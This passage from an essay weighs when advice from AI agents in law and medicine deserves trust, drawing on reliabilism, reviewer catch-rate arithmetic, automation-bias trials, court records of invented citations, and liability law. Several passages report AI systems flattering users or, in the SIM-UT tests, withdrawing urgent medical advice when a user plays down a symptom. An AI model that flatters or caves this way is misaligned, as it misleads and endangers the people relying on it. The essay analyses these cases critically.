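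In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, the law professor Cary Coglianese considers what this duty means for advice from AI. He asked ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit on ozone in the air. ChatGPT recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion and gave reasons. Coglianese argues that the agency could not lawfully adopt the new limit based on that answer alone. Officials would have to show that they had reviewed the health evidence, compared several limits, including the current one, and explained their choice.

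Coglianese thinks agencies may rely on an AI tool that has been shown to do a task better than people, and that deliberately refusing to use such a tool would almost certainly be arbitrary. But this is hard to show for a decision that is made only once. An agency can measure how often a tool sorts public comments correctly, whereas it sets only one national ozone limit, so there is no success rate to measure. In his view, the agency still has to do the usual analysis of costs and consequences.

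He bases this partly on the claim that language models predict words and don't compare the consequences of different policies. His legal argument doesn't need that claim, which is the critics' second premise, because the duty applies equally to a brilliant economist whose memo contains only the number 60.

An agency can also test more than Coglianese acknowledges. It could give an agent the evidence available before an old regulation took effect, block everything published later, and compare the agent's forecast with what economists eventually found. It could separately check whether the agent found the main studies and noticed their flaws. These tests would give officials a reason to trust or distrust parts of the analysis before signing it. Neither would prove that 60 is the right limit, because that also depends on how much a society will pay for cleaner air.

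## Whether trust depends on how an adviser reaches its answers

The critics' fourth premise is that advice, even from an accurate adviser, deserves trust only if the adviser assesses the evidence. They would therefore object to an agent's advice on the ozone limit even if somebody could measure how often it gets such limits right. Whether this premise is reasonable depends partly on what "trust" means.

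### Relying on an adviser and trusting one

The café owner relies on an agent if she acts on its memo, with or without good reason. Reliability is how often an adviser is right. Trust is an attitude, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes it from trustworthiness, the quality that makes somebody worth trusting. A client who hires a lawyer with excellent references has justified trust because she has good evidence, but her trust is not well-grounded if the lawyer forged the references. Before she acts, a client needs warranted trust, which is reliance backed by good reason to expect the adviser to be right in her case.

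High usage figures for legal AI are evidence only that people rely on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier reviews against treating observed reliance as trustworthiness. Citations can also raise readers' trust even when the sources only weakly support the answer.

The philosopher Annette Baier observed that people can feel betrayed by someone they trusted but only disappointed by an alarm clock that fails to ring. Many philosophers conclude that trust requires the right motive, such as goodwill, as well as competence. In that sense, probably nobody can trust a current agent, and critics can show this without experiments. But nobody can trust a thermometer in that sense either, and a nurse still has good reason to act on its reading. This definition of trust therefore doesn't settle whether the café owner should act on the memo.

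According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, philosophers also ask whether someone who closely monitors another person can still trust them. A lawyer who rereads every case in an agent's memo might rely on the agent without trusting it. Premise 4 therefore matters most when nobody checks the work.

People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, draw on the philosopher John Hardwig, who pointed out that nobody has time to master every subject. Hardwig thought it reasonable to take an expert's word if the expert is competent, truthful and aware of the limits of their expertise. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that a layperson's best evidence may be the expert's track record. For example, people who can't calculate when an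 eclipse will happen can still check whether an astronomer predicted it correctly.

### The doctor who has only read

Quattrociocchi writes in Scientific American that "something essential would dissolve" if a patient learned that her doctor had read millions of reports but never encountered a body. To see whether she would lose anything besides confidence in the doctor's accuracy, suppose she already knows that the doctor has advised 1,000 patients and was right about 900 of them. An ordinary doctor was also right about 900 of 1,000 similar patients.

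In the original story she has no such record, so the news about the doctor's training gives her reason to doubt the doctor's accuracy. Once she has seen the record, the news gives her much less reason for doubt.

Doctors also learn less from contact with patients than the story suggests. Few American doctors have ever seen a patient with rabies. They know from reading that they must treat a bite before symptoms begin, because rabies is almost always fatal once they do.

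But two doctors with equal scores can still differ. They may be right about different patients. The reader may do much worse when a new disease appears, or be slower to notice when a case is too hard. Quattrociocchi thinks the deeper problem with language models is of this last kind because, in his view, a model can't know when it is hallucinating. These are all differences in accuracy, though, and they would show up if somebody tested the doctors on the right patients.

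Suppose the reader matches the ordinary doctor on every kind of patient, adapts as well to new diseases and treatments, and admits ignorance as readily. The patient would then seem to get equally good advice from either. The theorem by Richens and Everitt suggests that anyone who kept deciding well under so many changes would have had to learn roughly what causes what, which weakens the objection that the reader still doesn't understand illness. If so, an adviser that assesses nothing could be accurate only while conditions stayed much the same.

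Marchal and colleagues at Google similarly argue that agents that reliably behave honestly and revise their beliefs do what a good human adviser does, "regardless of their internal states".

So premise 4 fails, because how an adviser reaches its answers is not a separate condition on trust. It is still evidence of which questions the adviser will get right, and a client often has little other evidence.

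### Medicine without mechanisms

In 2019, the philosopher Alex London argued that people who demand explanations from medical AI overlook how medicine works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible theories. Surgeons used to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because their theory of cancer implied this would stop it returning, until trials showed the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate systems a "lethal prejudice", and concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation.

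However, the trials that support aspirin are experiments in which doctors gave people the drug. A test of a program's predictions may involve no such intervention. London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and assigned a lower risk to those with asthma than to other patients. Its predictions matched the hospital's records because doctors sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who sent them home because of the low score would have put their lives at risk.

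London recommends using such a system only for the exact decision it has been tested on. The network could predict who would die under existing care, but its predictions didn't show who needed less care. London's rule is workable for a program with one job, but much harder to apply to an agent that accepts any question from a client.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the case for tested accuracy into a theory, which they call computational reliabilism. In their example, an AI system calculates chemotherapy doses by a method no doctor can follow. Doctors are justified in believing a dose if the system produces trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can establish that:

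1. Developers compare the system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
2. They check that the results don't depend on some incidental feature of how they built it.
3. Users look at its history of successes and failures.
4. Experts in the field assess it.

Durán and Jongsma don't think software for explaining an opaque system solves the problem, because doctors then have to trust the explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can make doctors who work with AI more accurate. Both points seem right, since an explanation can help a doctor spot a mistake without proving that the rest is sound.

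Similar caution applies to a language model's written reasoning. In Science News, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares it to the noises of exercise that someone makes on the phone to a fitness trainer without exercising.

### When a good record stops being good

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) object in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that a reliable system may not stay reliable. They imagine a program that has learned that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancer. When a scan is unclear, the program leans towards a severe diagnosis for those patients, which is right at first. Five years later, the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. The program's diagnoses may then lead to unnecessary surgery without anyone noticing, because after the operation a patient whose tumour was harmless looks much like one who was cured.

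They add that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change. OpenAI updated its legal product two months after launch, so a firm that had recorded the first version's mistakes would have had to start again.

The materials scientist Kevin Jablonka, who worked on the study of scientific agents that ignored their own evidence, told Science News that in science you usually can't trust a result unless you trust the process behind it. In that study, Ríos-García and colleagues give three reasons: the process determines whether a result counts as justified knowledge, whether people can predict the system's failures, and whether they can trust it beyond the conditions of the test. A reliabilist would dispute the first reason, but the other two are about accuracy, so Durán and Jongsma have good reason to accept them.

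Jablonka's rule makes most sense when nobody knows the right answer. Scientists can't check a new result against a known answer, so they examine the method instead. The café owner has the same problem, since no court has ruled on her clause. A single success is also weak evidence that an agent is reliable. In the two hardest kinds of task in Jablonka's study, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding on all of four to six attempts, although the models tested are now old.

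Another objection, from *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, is that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate ones they can't. Suppose clinicians are right 80% of the time on their own, and an opaque system is right 95% of the time. If they follow it for only half their patients, they will be right in 87.5% of cases. They would do better if they always followed an interpretable system that was right 90% of the time.

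### Ordinary and unusual clients

How an adviser works should matter even to a client who cares only about accuracy. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 legal questions, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 unusual. It gets 95% of the ordinary ones right by following the usual pattern, and 40% of the unusual ones. Its overall score is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 900 + 0.40 \times 100}{1000} = 89.5\%$$

The score is correct but badly misleading for a client with an unusual problem. It also depends on the mix of questions. If a new statute made half the cases unusual, the same agent would score 67.5%.

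A lawyer, by comparison, might get 90% of the ordinary cases right and pass 70 of the 100 unusual cases to a specialist. If the specialist gets 85% of those right and the lawyer gets half of the remaining 30 right, the overall score is about 88%. That is slightly below the agent's, but clients with unusual cases get correct advice 74.5% of the time instead of 40%. Once unusual cases make up 13% of the total, the lawyer scores higher overall. This lawyer has a sense of where their competence ends, which Hardwig asked of experts, but a buyer who looked only at the two original totals would have chosen the agent.

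The example also raises what philosophers call the generality problem for reliabilism. The agent's process could be described as "answering legal questions", which is 89.5% reliable, or as "answering unusual legal questions", which is 40% reliable. To judge how far to believe the memo, a client has to know which description fits her case, and that requires some idea of how the agent works.

Zhang and Li prove that for any record of an agent's work and its answer, two agents could produce exactly that record but respond differently if the evidence changed. A grader can't tell them apart by reading the original run, however carefully, and has to change the evidence and run the agent again.

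Such a test doesn't depend on any view of what has to happen inside the agent, so critics can use it to test how the agent reaches its answers without first deciding whether a machine can really judge.

In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) offer a related check for a single recommendation when nobody knows the right answer. They ask the model the same question repeatedly, then reword it, then add details that narrow the case, and finally move to related cases. The more of these steps the recommendation survives, the stronger its rating. If the agent recommends enforcing the clause but reverses its advice when told that the rival café is 40 miles away, the owner learns that she has to tell the agent the distance.

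Experts had grouped 40 of the test questions in advance by how much support they expected a recommendation to have. In all six models tested, the average rating never fell between one group and the next group with more expected support. But a stable answer can still be wrong. An agent that always says the landlord must repair the roof would pass many of these tests, and would fail only when the lease makes someone else responsible.

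### Compared with whom

London's standard is accuracy relative to the available alternatives, which differ from case to case. For a hospital with specialists on duty, the right comparison is with those specialists, but for a tenant whom legal aid has turned away, the alternative may be no advice at all. People who demand that an agent match the best specialist often don't say who would otherwise see the client.

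No advice is not always worse than poor advice. The earlier example gave the café owner $30,000 if she sued and won, and a loss of $20,000 if she sued and lost. If the agent tells her to sue, and advice of that kind is right as often as its overall score suggests, suing is worth

$$0.895 \times 30{,}000 - 0.105 \times 20{,}000 = \$24{,}750$$

on average. If her case is an unusual one and the advice is right only 40% of the time, the average is zero, and she would do as well to stay at home. A tenant who ignores an eviction notice will probably lose by default, so for the tenant even advice that works 40% of the time could be a great improvement.

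A firm deciding who should do its routine work can sensibly compare an agent with the average professional, as long as the average is for the same kind of case. The firm should also test the professional and the agent working together. Vendors have some freedom in choosing the comparison. Microsoft's diagnostic system, for example, looks better compared with generalists who work without reference books than with generalists who use them.

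Accepting agents because they are better than nothing can also change what other help people are offered. If a state decides that agents are good enough for poor tenants and cuts legal aid, some tenants who would have had a lawyer will not get one.

### Someone to answer for the advice

A patient may still have a reason to choose the ordinary doctor over an equally accurate reader. If the doctor misses an obvious tumour, she has to explain herself and may have to pay compensation. That threat probably makes her more careful, but her record already reflects the extra care. Compensation reduces the patient's loss from a mistake without making mistakes rarer, so the patient can reasonably prefer the doctor without having any more reason to believe her diagnosis.

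Accountability can protect patients even if the machine itself bears no consequences. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how one works. A vendor could also accept liability for its agent's advice. A lack of accountability is therefore a good reason to object to many current products, but it doesn't depend on whether the model reasons or correlates.

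Accuracy also can't settle questions of value. In another example from Durán and Jongsma, an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first. Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque system could make such a choice without anyone noticing, for example by recommending the chemotherapy that extends life the most to a patient who cares more about avoiding pain.

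An adviser's reasons are useful because they show a client which values the advice rests on. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the family. Each person saw advice from three chatbots. People most often chose the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour, picking it 40% of the time. They chose the chatbot that agreed with them on the decision but gave reasons they didn't share about 30% of the time.

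This is evidence of what people like. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so it doesn't show that sharing a client's values makes an adviser more accurate. People were also warier of letting a chatbot act for them than of getting its advice. When Park and colleagues asked people which chatbot they would use for new tasks, they chose none of them 12% of the time if the chatbot would only give advice, and 38% of the time if it would act for them.

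### Systems built to track evidence

If clients have good reason to care how an adviser works, developers could design the process for it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe such a system, which they call Scientist AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are developing it at the nonprofit LawZero. A question about the café owner's clause would go through three stages:

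1. Before training, software turns most texts into records of who claimed what. A blog post becomes "a law firm claimed in March that Ohio courts enforce two-year clauses". Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs go in as facts.
2. In training, the model also has to estimate the probability of a separate statement, "Ohio courts enforce two-year clauses", as a possible explanation of why people made the claims they did.
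3. When somebody asks, the system gives its probability, or withholds it if a safety check finds too much risk of harm.

The target is the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach from the same records. If $D$ is the collection of records, $x$ the situation and $y$ the statement in question, the model's answer $Q$ should satisfy

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid x, D)$$

Training never rewards the model for what happens after it answers, so it has no incentive to please the client. This addresses a weakness of commercial agents. A company that wants to keep its subscribers has some reason to look after their interests, but it may keep them just as well by flattering them.

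In theory, the design also addresses Quattrociocchi's complaint that language models can't represent truth, because it assigns separate probabilities to "someone claimed this" and "this is true". A critic who would accept advice from such a system objects to how developers train today's models, not to learning from text itself.

Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the first stage but have no finished algorithm for it. Sorting claims from facts is difficult in law, where a judge's statement that a clause is void can itself make it void. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the records would be claims, so the model would rarely see a confirmed fact of the kind it has to estimate. The researchers reply that training the model to explain the claims gives it practice, but acknowledge that only experiments can show whether this works. Their safety proof doesn't cover mistakes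 caused by too little data, and they don't promise that the system would find the right answer to a moral question.

LawZero's *Your AI sounds confident but that doesn't mean it's right* makes the case to the public less carefully. It states that the vast majority of AIs treat almost everything online as equally true. The experiments on sources contradict this, because most of the models tested gave some kinds of source more weight than others.

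*Truth for Believable AI* (2026) proposes a simpler layer around an existing model. Each claim carries a confidence score and a label for its origin: the model's memory, a retrieved document, an inference or something the user said. A fixed table then determines how firmly the system states the claim. The software assigns the label based on how the claim arrived, so the model can't present a memory as a citation. At least two separate procedures estimate the confidence, but they use the same underlying model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent advisers.

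## Whether the people who take the advice can check it

Most products on sale rely on a simpler protection, a person who reviews the advice before anyone acts on it. Microsoft sells its Legal Agent on that condition, and in the Nairobi trial a clinician made every decision. The protection depends on how many of the agent's mistakes the reviewer catches.

### What a reviewer has to do

A lawyer who reviews the agent's memo on the café owner's clause has to open each cited source and confirm that it supports the memo. The lawyer also has to notice what the memo leaves out, such as an Ohio judge's power to shorten the two years to one.

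Software can do part of the checking. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists common mistakes and what catches each one. A free lookup tool shows whether a cited case exists, and a citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case, shows whether it is still good law. But someone has to read a real case carefully to see that it doesn't support the point, and only a lawyer who knows the client will spot a needless concession or a dropped argument. Hicks cites tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes made these last two mistakes.

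To catch an omission, the reviewer must already know the missing point or repeat some of the research. If a memo cites 30 authorities and each takes ten minutes to read, the lawyer needs five hours to read them all before looking for omissions. A firm that bought the agent to save time will be tempted to skip some of the checking.

### How a better agent can let more mistakes through

Let $e$ be the share of memos with a serious error and $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The share of memos that reach a client with an error is

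$$e \times (1 - c)$$

If 10% of memos contain an error and the reviewer catches 70% of them, 3% of memos reach clients with an error. Suppose a new version of the agent makes errors in only 5% of memos, but the reviewer, who now seldom finds any, pays less attention and catches only 30%. Then 3.5% of memos reach clients with an error, slightly more than before, even though the agent makes half as many. To keep the rate at or below 3%, the reviewer would have to catch at least 40% of the faulty memos.

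Psychologists have good evidence that attention drops in this way. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research on automation in aviation and medicine, which attributes unquestioning acceptance of a machine's advice partly to how people divide their attention. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

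Even so, the total number of misses fell. In a thousand images, the searchers would miss about 35 tools in the first case and 3 in the second. So boredom alone will seldom cancel out a large improvement in an agent.

A reversal is more likely if the remaining mistakes are also harder to see. Suppose 10 in 100 memos contain an error. Seven of them cite invented cases, which a lookup tool catches, and three misread real cases, which nobody catches. A new model that never invents a case makes 70% fewer errors, but clients are no safer because the tool was already catching the errors it eliminated.

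### Invented cases in court

Court filings are the best public record of people failing to catch AI errors, because opposing lawyers check each other's citations and judges write about the errors they find. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

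Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, analysed the database in October. Of the 1,492 US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by early October. We can't calculate an error rate from these numbers, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. They also don't count punishments, because some entries record only a warning.

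The number of cases worldwide has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. The latest figures may still rise a little, because Charlotin adds some cases late. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23, and at most 117 of those can be fourth-quarter cases, so at least 33 were older.

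The number of mistakes that courts notice could fall because there are fewer mistakes or because the mistakes are harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Many of these errors cite real cases, so a tool that only checks whether a case exists would miss them.

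Among US lawyers whom courts ordered to pay, the median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, by Vaquill AI's count. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his invented citations. The judge had already ended the case over those citations.

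Judges tend to be harsher when a lawyer hides the mistake. On November 24, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four cases that didn't exist and misrepresented seven others. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal court asked her for copies of the four cases, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include them. The suspension was also for other misconduct, such as neglecting clients.

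### Why lawyers still miss them

After three years of headlines about invented cases, lawyers can hardly claim not to know about the problem. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court that he wouldn't cite invented cases again, then cited another in the next sentence. The article's explanations include time pressure, advertising and a tendency to believe that machines know more than they do. People who never discover an AI tool's mistakes also have no reason to start checking.

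Buying a specialist product doesn't remove the risk. In a case before another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. Vaquill AI quotes the court's warning that the risk remains even when "trusted legal technology providers" sponsor the tool. Most entries don't identify the tool, but of the 117 US lawyer entries that do, roughly 30 to 40 name one sold to lawyers.

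A second reviewer helps only if they have time to read the work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware brief that cited invented authorities. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

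Unlike court records, experiments can measure how often professionals accept bad advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ordinary references. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Those doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who got error-free advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* puts the gap at 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The advice was wrong in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. A separate experiment with 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping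 and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is, because wrong recommendations lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

Experienced professionals are better than novices at catching wrong advice, but they still miss much of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong so often, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary practice.

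Vendors often answer such worries by pointing to their citations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors respond when they read them. Each of 46 doctors first answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease without AI help. They then saw an AI tool's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

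Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which is a substantial benefit. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The danger showed in the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the tool was wrong:

| How the doctor judged the tool's citations | Cases | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the tool's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

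If an answer is wrong, no passage could have established it. Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that decides the question. A lawyer can be misled in the same way when reading a real case that doesn't support the memo.

The numbers in this table are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing. A doctor who already doubted her answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch answers. The study also had no group that saw the tool's answers without citations, so it doesn't show that removing the citations would help.

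The doctors would also have scored a few points higher if they had always copied the tool, which was right about 87% of the time on the 192 questions whose citations three doctors rated. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials in which doctors working with a model similarly didn't reliably beat the model alone. Reviewers let some bad answers through and overrule some good ones. But these were written cases, and a clinic still needs somebody to examine the patient and notice what the description left out.

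### Laypeople and chatbots

People who consult a chatbot at home have to check its advice without professional training. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, cites surveys suggesting that one in six American adults ask a chatbot for health information at least once a month. The Oxford-led team randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

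Each participant read about a patient and imagined being that person. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants chose among five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
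|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Suggested by the model in conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Listed by the participant afterwards | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |

The table shows two losses. The first occurred partly because people didn't tell the model enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

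The second loss comes closer to measuring directly whether laypeople can check advice. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 39% were correct, so participants picked out the good suggestions only slightly better than random choice would have.

Participants with a chatbot chose the right action less than 45% of the time, about the same as the control group. The control group was better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of the chatbot users. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

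All three models are now old, and a newer one that asks better questions should reduce the first loss. It may do less about the second, which depends on how people interpret the answer. The participants were acting from a written description of their symptoms. Real patients have more reason to take care, but they don't get such a description. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the scores were higher and only weakly related to the results with people. Microsoft's diagnostic test also used simulated patients, which is another reason for caution about it.

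### Wording that invites belief

A layperson who can't judge the content of an answer may go by how it sounds. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Hedged wording can make people less likely to accept an AI's answers. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The benefit depends on the AI hedging the answers that are more likely to be wrong, because users would learn to ignore hedges that appeared in every sentence.

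*SIM-UT* (2026) also cites research in which people rated flattering replies as better and more trustworthy. In the paper's own tests, simulated users described emergencies, such as a baby moving less in the womb, to chatbots that advise on how urgent symptoms are. The chatbots recognised the emergencies at first, but often withdrew their urgent advice when the user played down the symptom without adding any facts.

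In tests for a service in Kenya, the chatbots kept to the urgent advice in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. After revisions, the versions built on ChatGPT and on MedGemma, an open medical model, did so in all of them. User ratings wouldn't have revealed the fault, since someone who has just heard good news is unlikely to complain.

### Measures that improve checking

General warnings help a little. In a Boston University experiment described by Scientific American, researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warned students checked its summaries significantly more often, but not its mathematics. Some said they trusted it with mathematics anyway, and others said they ran out of time. In an experiment at the Wharton School, immediate feedback and cash rewards for right answers reduced but did not eliminate people's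 deference to faulty AI.

Training can make doctors better at using a model. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) mentions a trial in which a course in AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. But the doctors in the Pakistani trial had also taken such a course, and the planted errors still misled them.

Warnings about a particular answer look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 trained doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light and the average rating from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others,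 though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

If planted errors reduced these doctors' performance about as much as they did for the group in Pakistan, the lights recovered roughly half the loss. The lights probably work by showing reviewers where to look. Suppose a memo contains 100 claims, 5 of them wrong, and the lawyer has time to check 20. Checking at random will catch one error on average. If a warning system marks 20 claims red, including four of the five wrong ones, the lawyer can catch those four by checking the red claims.

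The fifth error would then have a green light, and the lawyer may be less likely than before to look at it. Models from different companies also miss some of the same errors, and an error that all of them miss would look safe. The trial used deliberate, clinically significant errors, which other models may detect more easily than the mistakes an agent makes by itself.

A firm can also measure how well its reviewers check. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and record whether the screener notices. A law firm could similarly plant errors in a few memos, such as a misread case or a missing key exception, and correct them before the memos went to clients. The firm could then estimate $c$, the catch rate, for each kind of mistake. Without that estimate, a client who is told that a lawyer reviews every memo knows very little about how many mistakes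 the review catches.

### Who answers for bad advice

When a lawyer files an agent's work, the lawyer answers for it. Rule 11 of the US federal courts requires whoever signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, says that how much checking a lawyer needs to do depends on the tool and the task. Some courts have added explicit rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new state rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. Doctors likewise remain responsible for the care they give.

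A layperson who acts on a chatbot's advice has no such professional to blame, and the developer's terms usually leave the risk with the user. In its terms as of 2025, OpenAI told users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the fees the user had paid in the previous year. If a court enforced that limit, the café owner could recover very little of the $20,000 she lost on a hopeless lawsuit. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy also bars people from using its models to give others tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement from a licensed professional. These terms make users responsible for checking the advice, and Bean and colleagues found that users are poor at this.

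Recent laws mostly restrict what an AI system may do or how it may be presented. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from suggesting that an AI system's health advice comes from a licensed professional. Neither law requires a developer to compensate someone simply because its system's general medical advice was wrong.

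Courts have begun to hear disputes about such advice. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case concerned a company's statements about its own product. In March 2026, the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled. The insurer was the woman's opponent and sought compensation for the cost of fighting her filings.

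People who use a chatbot in place of a lawyer may also lose confidentiality. A New York federal court ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026), so the other side may be able to get them as evidence. If the café owner types her doubts about her case into a chatbot, her former manager's lawyer might read them.

A 2024 European directive treats software, including AI, as a product and will let people claim compensation for harm from defects without proving that the maker was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so it might help a patient made ill by bad advice, but not a business owner who lost a lawsuit. The patient would still have to convince a court that the wrong advice was a defect in the software and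 that it caused the harm.
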